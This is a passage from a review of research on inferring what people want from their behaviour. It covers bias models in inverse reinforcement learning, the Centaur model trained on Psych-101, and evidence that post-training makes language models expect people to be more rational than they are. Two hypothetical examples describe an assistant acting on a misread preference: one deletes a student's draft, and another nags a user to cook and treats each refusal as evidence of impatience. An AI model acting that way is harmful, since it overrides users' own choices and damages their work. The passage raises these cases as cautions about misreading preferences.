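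In the first test, the simulated people acted in 20 randomly generated environments, each with ten situations and two actions. The observer started with 64 equally likely reward functions and updated their probabilities after watching up to 30 steps. Chan and colleagues scored the observer by log loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the true reward function, so lower is better.

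An observer that assumed Boltzmann noise when the person had a different bias did so badly that in some cases it would have done better to ignore the behaviour and keep its starting probabilities. A second environment, a grid of slippery ice with holes and two rewards, shows why. A person with a short planning horizon walks to the nearby reward because the other is too far away for them to consider. The observer assumes they considered both, so it concludes that the nearby reward can't be much smaller than the other.

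The observer often did much better than with the noise model when it knew the type of bias but assumed the wrong strength. It also did better when it confused two forms of short-sightedness, a low γ and a short horizon.

### How a mistake can reveal more than a good choice

Chan and colleagues found that every bias except loss aversion had at least one setting at which a correctly modelled person revealed more than a rational one, given enough data. They had expected perfectly rational people to be the easiest to learn from. For example, suppose one option is worth nothing and the other is worth either 1 or 3. A rational person always picks the valuable option, so an observer cannot tell from their choices whether it is worth 1 or 3. A Boltzmann person with β = 1 picks it 73% of the time if it is worth 1 and 95% if it is worth 3, so the observer can tell the two cases apart.

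Systematic biases can have the same effect. On the icy grid, a rational person takes a detour to a reward worth 4 whether the nearer reward is worth 1 or nothing. A person who looks only five steps ahead goes to the nearer reward if it is worth 1, but not if it is worth nothing.

The driving test used a simulated motorist who wanted to merge into the right lane without losing speed. The observer had to work out which of four weights the motorist placed on speed. An observer with no information would give each weight a probability of 25%, for a log loss of about 1.386.

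| Planning horizon (steps) | Log loss | Equivalent probability for the true weight |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 50% |
| 5 | 0.824 | 44% |
| 7 | 1.383 | 25% |

At a horizon of 7, the motorist merged between two cars whatever the weight on speed, so the observer learned almost nothing about that weight. At the shorter horizons, the motorist left the road to overtake if the weight was high enough and merged otherwise.

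These figures are a best case, because the observer knew the planning horizon exactly. In the random environments, the comparison with rational people also used the most favourable setting of each bias, and many other settings made inference harder. The most informative setting was a form of optimism, a bias that fitting β did nothing to correct in Ghosal and colleagues' simulations. Optimism may therefore be among the biases most worth modelling explicitly. Chan and colleagues concede that benefiting from a bias, rather than only limiting the damage, requires a precise model of it. They also suggest training people to act short-sightedly when demonstrating a task to a robot, though they did not try this.

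### What drivers overlook

Attention is another limit to model, since a person who overlooks an object can look as if they don't mind it. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, assume that a driver plans with a simplified picture of the road that includes only some of the objects on it. A picture scores well if the plan it produces works on the real road, and loses a point for each object it includes. Habit also biases the driver toward including or leaving out certain objects. For example, a driver from North Dakota may have learned to look for ice, while one from southern California may not have.

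Banerjee and colleagues simulated 1,000 drivers in a simple world, gave them different biases towards ice, traffic cones and parked cars, and tried to recover the biases from their routes. This worked well for ice and cones but less well for parked cars. Hitting a parked car carries such a large penalty that planning usually overrides a habit of ignoring them, so the habit rarely shows in the routes.

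They also tested whether standard inverse reinforcement learning could explain a driver who tends to ignore ice. They gave it the true rewards and let it add a bonus for driving on ice between cones, assume random error and change the discount rate. The driver used two icy patches about equally, but the fitted model mostly used the first, moved more erratically and sometimes failed to reach the goal. In this scenario, no reward the method could add reproduced the driver's behavior as a preference for ice.

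The method also recovered biases in ten traffic scenes recorded by the driverless-car company Waymo, using about 12 minutes of driving per driver. The drivers under study were again simulated, though the other cars followed their recorded paths. In all these tests, Banerjee and colleagues supplied the true reward function and inferred only the bias. An assistant learning what someone wants has to infer both, so it faces Armstrong and Mindermann's ambiguity.

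### How far ahead people look

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) models how 52 participants guided a figure across a busy simulated road and how 47 participants overtook cars on a simulated highway. The standard method assumes that people add up rewards over the whole future. The paper's method trains several policies that pursue the same rewards but add them up over different numbers of steps, from 2 to 10 for pedestrians and from 12 to 24 for drivers. A separate program then learns how much weight to give each policy in each situation.

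Kim, Jeong and colleagues tested the methods on road layouts and traffic that they had kept out of training. They measured how often participants took the action that a model rated most likely.

| Method | Pedestrians | Drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, whole future | 0.549 | 0.629 |
| One limited horizon | 0.610 | 0.654 |
| Horizon varies with the situation | 0.647 | 0.718 |
| Copying actions, no reward function | 0.689 | 0.794 |

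Limiting the horizon accounts for most of the improvement among pedestrians, while letting the horizon vary accounts for most of the improvement among drivers. Programs that copied the participants' actions predicted at least as well as any other method in both tasks. A simple rule based on the time left before a collision matched them on the highway, at 0.794, but scored only 0.485 at the crossing. This fits Gigerenzer's view that a heuristic suits some environments and not others, although it does not show that the drivers used the rule.

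Better prediction would matter more for AI alignment if it came with a better account of what people want, but the experiment provides no evidence that it does. The rewards inferred by the new and standard methods had an average correlation of about 0.75 for pedestrians and 0.86 for drivers, nearly as high as between repeated runs of either method. Adding limited foresight therefore changed the predicted actions much more than the inferred preferences. Both methods may have found roughly the right preferences, or they may have made the same mistake. The experiment can't distinguish these possibilities because nobody knows the participants' true reward functions.

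It is also uncertain whether the inferred horizon measures foresight. Participants whose horizon varied less tended to be more anxious, but this correlation was no longer significant after controlling for their task scores. Kim, Jeong and colleagues suggest putting people under time pressure to see whether the inferred horizon shrinks.

### Proposals that people can check

An assistant can also use a model of cognitive limits to decide what to offer. A programmer may reject a sweeping rewrite of their code because they can't check it, even if it is better than a small fix they would accept. In *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2026), a simulated user is more likely to accept proposals that improve their work more and change it less. The assistant uses each reply to learn the user's goal and how much effort checking takes, and it plans two proposals ahead.

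When checking took a lot of effort, this assistant reached the user's goal in 51.5% of runs. An assistant that learned the same things but planned only one proposal ahead reached it in 21.5%, and one that ignored the effort of checking never reached it. When checking took little effort, planning further ahead did not help. Zhu and colleagues also proved that, under their model, the proposal that reveals most about a user's limits is one the user will probably reject. Their simulated users followed the acceptance rule that the assistant assumed, so the model still needs a test with real users.

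### When the chosen bias is wrong

The most practical objection to this approach is that people have too many biases, and that these change from task to task. For example, when cars were close, Kim, Jeong and colleagues' model gave more weight to short horizons for pedestrians and to long ones for drivers. A developer who measured pedestrians' foresight at the crossing and applied the result to drivers on the highway would have shifted the weights in the wrong direction.

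One reply is to specify only part of the model in advance. *Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021) takes this middle course between assuming nothing about a person and assuming perfect rationality. For instance, a researcher specifies some features of how a doctor decides, then uses the doctor's decisions to infer others, such as how optimistic their beliefs are or how flexibly they act. This allows for variation between people and tasks, but each feature left open adds another possible explanation for the same behaviour. Another reply, from resource-rational analysis, is that a few underlying costs should generate many biases and predict how they change. The hotel example works this way only because the costs were given; for most everyday tasks, someone would have to measure them.

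Assuming the wrong bias can also do harm. Some people order takeaways because they like them. An assistant that attributes the habit to impatience may nag them to cook, and treat each refusal as further evidence of impatience. Gigerenzer makes a similar complaint about governments, which have used research on bias to justify steering people's choices. Defenders of building in specific biases can answer that assuming noise instead also fails whenever the bias is real. They can add that Chan and colleagues' observer coped with many errors about a bias's strength. But when Chan and colleagues gave the observer the wrong type of bias, they only swapped one form of short-sightedness for another, so their result offers little reassurance about an observer that mistakes optimism for impatience or treats a genuine preference as a bias.

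Finally, some errors do not seem to come from limited resources. A person short of time or memory should respond too little to evidence, not in the opposite direction. Yet in one experiment, religious believers read a fabricated news report that undermined their faith, and those who accepted the report as true ended up with stronger faith. In another, people lifted a heavy box by itself and then together with two light ones, and judged that the single box weighed more than all three.

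Proponents of resource-rational analysis reply that they use it to build models and do not claim that minds are optimal. When a prediction fails, researchers revise their assumptions about the mind's limits. If they can invent limits too freely, they could explain almost any behaviour after the event, and proponents have welcomed calls to restrict which limits a model may include. Gigerenzer favours a stricter test, in which researchers fit a model to some of the data and judge it by how well it predicts the rest. He cites a 2014 review of 50 years of evidence, which found that economists' utility functions predicted new choices poorly or not at all.

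## Learning human behaviour, errors included, from data

Noise models and models of known biases both require a researcher to specify in advance how people err, and any list of biases will be incomplete. The alternative is to record what people do in many situations and train a model to find patterns in their errors, including errors nobody has named.

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) made an early attempt to learn human biases from data in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. They describe a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, but misses the deadline. An observer who assumes that human errors are random noise can't tell whether the student underestimated the work or wanted to finish late. One who assumes hyperbolic discounting may conclude that the student enjoys long nights of writing. An assistant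 acting on that conclusion might delete the draft so that the student could write it again.

### A network in place of the planner

Shah and colleagues trained a neural network to act as the planner, taking a map of the environment and a reward function and producing a policy. Its layers imitate the repeated updates of the Bellman equation. When the rewards were known, they adjusted the network until its policies matched the person's. They then inferred unknown rewards by holding the network fixed and adjusting the reward function until the network's policy matched the observed behaviour.

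Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem means that this cannot work without further assumptions, since the network could learn to ignore the reward. Shah and colleagues first assume that a person plans in the same way in similar environments. That still leaves the perverse planner, who can be equally consistent. They therefore add one of two other assumptions:

- The observer knows what the person wants in some tasks. It learns the planner from those tasks and uses it to infer the rewards in the rest, much as Ghosal and colleagues' calibration stage does for β.
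- The person is close to optimal. The network first learns to imitate a perfect planner, and then the network and the rewards are adjusted together to fit the person.

They tested both versions on simulated people moving around small grids. The people were a perfect planner, five planners with systematic biases, and a noisy version of each. To score each method, they calculated what share of the maximum true reward a perfect planner would earn by pursuing the inferred rewards. A network trained to imitate a perfect planner, and which therefore assumed no errors, scored 67.0% on average, and one that assumed Boltzmann noise scored 79.7%. The version that learned from known rewards scored 89.5%, and the version that assumed near-optimality scored 86.4%.

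Learning the planner therefore worked better than assuming the wrong one when a network did the planning in both cases. But the network planned inaccurately. Shah and colleagues also tried an exact calculation that assumed no bias.

| Simulated person | Network trained on known rewards | Exact planner that assumes no bias |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect planner | 86.9% | 98.1% |
| Hyperbolic discounter who doesn't foresee temptation | 91.1% | 96.1% |
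| Overconfident about likely outcomes | 82.1% | 97.5% |
| Boltzmann noise only | 91.4% | 8.7% |

For the overconfident person, using a network did more harm than ignoring the bias. Shah and colleagues concluded that this harm was much larger than the benefit of learning, and that AI systems would need a middle ground between learned and hand-built models for the foreseeable future. Their figures support the first conclusion only for people who make no random errors. With Boltzmann noise, the exact planner failed almost completely, although one that allowed for noise might have worked.

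The assumption that people plan consistently is also a strong one. Shah and colleagues accept that people probably have different biases in different tasks, and in the study by Kim, Jeong and colleagues, pedestrians and drivers seemed to look ahead differently.

### Ten million human choices

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) assembled the Psych-101 dataset for *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. The dataset contains transcripts from 160 psychology experiments in which 60,092 participants made 10.7 million choices. Each transcript gives the instructions, what the participant saw, and how they responded. The experiments cover memory, learning, planning over several steps, and choices between options with unknown payouts.

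They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, on these transcripts. They kept its original parameters fixed and added 0.15% as many new ones, which they trained to make the participants' actual responses more probable. The resulting model, Centaur, takes a description of an experiment and a participant's choices so far, and gives a probability for each possible next choice. Unlike Shah and colleagues' network, which learned a planner that takes the reward as a separate input, Centaur learns only the policy, and no part of it represents what the participant wants.

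Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on 90% of the participants in each experiment and tested it on the other 10%. They also tested it on experiments that were not in the training data. One replaced a story about spaceships with a story about magic carpets, one added a third option to a two-option task, and one used logic problems from a law school admission test. The scores are log losses, so lower is better.

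| Test | Centaur | Llama without the training | Established cognitive models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| New story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Third option added | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logic problems | 1.65 | 1.92 | None available |

For new participants, Centaur's score is equivalent to giving each actual response a probability of 64%, against 57% for the cognitive models. The gain is modest but very consistent, with Centaur beating the specialised models in all but one of the experiments where the researchers compared them. The cognitive model did worst when the task gained a third option. Its parameters came from the two-option version, and it scored 0.98, little better than the 1.10 from guessing evenly among three options. This model did not carry over to the new task, although advocates of hand-built models expect them to do so.

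Centaur can also generate behaviour when its own earlier choices are fed back as input. In a two-option task, it earned an average of 54.1 points, compared with 52.8 for people. In a set of economic games, it predicted people's moves with 64% accuracy but an artificial agent's with only 35%, which suggests it had learned something specific to people. Binz and colleagues acknowledge that their participants came mostly from Western, educated and rich societies, and that the dataset leaves out experiments that cannot be put into words.

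### What Centaur uses to predict

A model can predict well for the wrong reasons. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, took the four tasks on which Centaur fitted people best and changed the model's input. In one task, participants see trees with different amounts of leaves and branches, choose whether to plant each one, and learn from the points they get which trees grow well in which garden.

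First, Liu and Ding deleted the instructions but kept the record of trees, key presses and points. Next, they replaced the instructions with an order to always answer J. In both conditions, Centaur still beat the cognitive models in all four tasks and ordinary Llama in two. Finally, when they deleted everything except the sequence of keys, Centaur still beat the cognitive models in two of the four tasks. It did worse in every condition than it had with the true instructions, so it was using them to some extent. Liu and Ding conclude that it relies on superficial statistical patterns and does not truly understand the tasks.

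Some of this evidence is weaker than the rest. Anyone could work out most of the task from the record of trees and points, without instructions. The false instruction is also a doubtful test, because the participants in the record kept pressing other keys. A model trained to predict their next choice should disregard an instruction they were plainly not following.

The result with keys alone is harder to dismiss. Without trees or points, Centaur could predict choices only from habits such as repeating a key or switching between keys. Part of its lead over the cognitive models may therefore come from capturing these habits better. The habits are real features of human behaviour, and a predictor should use them, but they are little evidence of how people weigh information and even less of what they want. Liu and Ding do not think their results invalidate the general approach, but they recommend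 testing such models on unusual cases.

Lehmen, Wyrich and colleagues (2026) ran one such test in *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition*, using nine earlier studies in which people read computer code and answered questions about it, a task far from anything in Psych-101. Centaur predicted the answers better than Llama in seven of the nine studies, though the overall difference was small (a log loss of 1.63 against Llama's 1.85).

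Lehmen and colleagues then removed different parts of the input. Without a participant's earlier answers, Centaur's advantage over Llama more than doubled, so Llama had depended on those answers more. Without the code or the task description, the advantage shrank. These results are evidence against the view that Centaur only continues patterns in people's responses. However, its advantage also grew when they removed all the information at once, probably because it had been trained to predict single-character answers. Some of its lead is therefore just familiarity with the format of experiments.

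### Prediction without explanation

Even if Centaur uses the right information, its success may reveal little about how people think. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, call Centaur a step towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition. No serious theory of memory allows memories to become easier to recall the longer ago they were formed, but Orr and colleagues argue that Centaur could learn that pattern as easily as the real one if the training data contained it. They also point out that "bounded rationality" has meaning only if someone specifies the bounds, and Centaur doesn't specify any.

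Critics also make the more practical objection that Centaur reads a written version of the experiment, while the original participants often saw pictures or had to respond within a time limit. Nobody has given that written version to people, so we don't know whether they would behave the same way.

In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) gave other language models information about the structure of one planning task central to the claims about Centaur, without training them on human choices. Some of these models fitted people's behaviour about as well as Centaur did. If systems built in different ways can fit the same behaviour, a good fit can't show that any of them works as a person does. They compare this to aeroplanes and birds, which both fly but by different mechanisms.

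Centaur's developers concede much of this, writing in *Automated scientific minimization of regret* (Binz, Rmus and colleagues, 2025) that highly predictive models "offer limited insight into the underlying cognitive mechanisms". The original paper presents Centaur as a step towards a theory that still has to be developed from it. On the narrower question of generalisation, the developers have since reported that Centaur fits people's behaviour better than its base model does in further experiments outside its training data.

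An AI assistant that only needs to predict behaviour, such as whether a busy reader will miss the last line of an email, does not need to model the mechanism behind it.

### Do ordinary language models expect people to err?

Most AI systems that deal with people are general-purpose language models, which are trained on a great deal of text about human behaviour but have had no training like Centaur's. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) asked several models from 2024 to predict people's choices between gambles in 9,831 problems. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with the rule of always taking the gamble with the higher average payout, while people's real choices correlated at only 0.48. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to predict what monkeys would choose, its answers came closer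 to what people had chosen.

The same paper tested the reverse problem, inferring what someone likes from what they chose. GPT-4o's inferences correlated at 0.97 with people's. People also tend to assume that others choose rationally, even though they often do not do so themselves. A chatbot could therefore misread a user's mistake as a preference, and a human rater checking its work would probably agree with it.

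Newer models do not all err in this direction. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) tested several families of language models with experiments that psychologists and economists had designed to reveal human biases. More advanced models answered more like people on questions about preferences, but often gave the rational answer on questions about beliefs. However, the experiments tested the models' own answers, and a model that answers rationally could still correctly predict that people will not.

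One likely source of the problem is post-training, which turns a base model that only continues text into a helpful assistant. In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) compared 120 base models with their post-trained versions on 10,050 human decisions in games with several rounds, such as bargaining. The base models predicted people better in 213 of 235 comparisons. The post-trained models won by about four to one in single-round games, and they also won on simple lotteries. Shapira and colleagues suggest that post-training shifts predictions towards what people ought to do. This helps when people behave roughly as textbooks prescribe, but not when they retaliate or hold grudges.

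*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in Psych-201, a successor to Psych-101 with 25.9 million responses from 208,021 participants. Post-training made models worse at predicting people in almost every comparison, whether it taught them to follow instructions, to reason or to process images. The table shows how much instruction training worsened predictions, on average, in four generations of Qwen, a family of open models. The effects are given as Cohen's *d*, which expresses a difference relative to the spread of the data. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect.

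| Model generation | Loss of fit to human behaviour (*d*) |
|---|---|
| Qwen2 | 0.02 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.04 |
| Qwen3 | 0.13 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.16 |

These losses are small but growing, even though the base models have become better at predicting people. They were largest in experiments on language and reasoning. Binz and colleagues suggest that training a model to reason correctly may overwrite what it had learned about human shortcuts. They tested only models with open weights, so the size of the effect in the leading commercial systems is unknown.

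Also giving the models details about each participant, including age, nationality, education and questionnaire results, made almost no difference to predictions about individuals. An assistant therefore can't rely on such facts to predict its user's mistakes.

Post-training can also improve predictions of human behaviour. Centaur, itself a post-trained model, fitted people better than its base model did on new tasks in Psych-201, with an average effect of 0.28. The difference lies in the goal of the training, since Centaur was trained to give the answers people give, while assistants are trained to give good answers.

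### Which choices were mistakes

Suppose a future model predicts people's behaviour perfectly. Someone says they want to cook but orders a takeaway on 8 evenings out of 10, and the model correctly predicts which evenings. Its forecasts would be the same whether this person is giving in to impatience or likes takeaways. An assistant could use the forecasts to order the food early or to suggest a recipe, but they give no reason to choose one over the other.

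An appendix to Shah and colleagues' paper shows that a method can predict behaviour well but infer rewards badly, or the reverse. It reports how often each method predicted a simulated person's moves after the walls of the grid had changed. Two versions of the network trained together with the rewards, but only one started out as a near-perfect planner. That version predicted about 63% of a perfect planner's moves, while the other predicted 72%. Yet pursuing the rewards inferred by the more predictive version earned less than 3% of the maximum, compared with more than 86% for the version that started as a near-perfect planner. The more predictive network and its rewards had adapted to each other, so together they fitted the behaviour, but the rewards were useless to any other planner. The exact calculation recovered rewards that earned 98% of the maximum but predicted only 26% of the moves,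 partly because several moves were often equally good.

Psychology experiments can narrow this gap because researchers often tell participants what to aim for. When people earn points for planting the right trees, a researcher knows roughly what they want and can treat many of their lost points as errors. Such data could satisfy Shah and colleagues' assumption that some rewards are known, if people make similar errors in their own lives as in experiments.

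A learned predictor can also help researchers build models they can understand. Binz, Rmus and colleagues propose using Centaur to find faults in a simpler model of how people decide. They tried this on an experiment in which participants judged which of two products was better. Four experts had approved or rejected each product, and participants knew each expert's reliability (90%, 80%, 70% or 60%).

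The method starts with a simple rule written as computer code, such as "follow the most reliable expert who prefers one product". A program picks out the choices that Centaur predicted clearly better than the rule did. Since these choices were predictable, the rule must be missing something. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, reads the choices and the code, then rewrites the rule. After five rounds, the average score on a measure that penalises both bad predictions and extra parameters had fallen to 80.7, close to Centaur's 72.5. The best rule, which counted every expert's opinion but gave extra weight to the most reliable one, scored 71.7.

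Unlike Centaur, a rule of this kind can be checked for mistakes. Suppose the 90% expert prefers product A, the 70% and 60% experts prefer B, and the 80% expert rates them equally. If the experts judge independently and neither product is favoured at the start, the odds that A is better are 9 × 3/7 × 2/3, or about 2.6 to 1, which is a probability of 72%. Giving extra weight to the best expert and choosing A is therefore sensible, even though more experts prefer B.

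That calculation used the experts' reliability and the goal of picking the better product, both of which came from the experimenters rather than from Centaur. A researcher could use the same method to find a readable rule for when someone orders takeaways, but would still need to know what that person wanted from dinner before calling any order a mistake.
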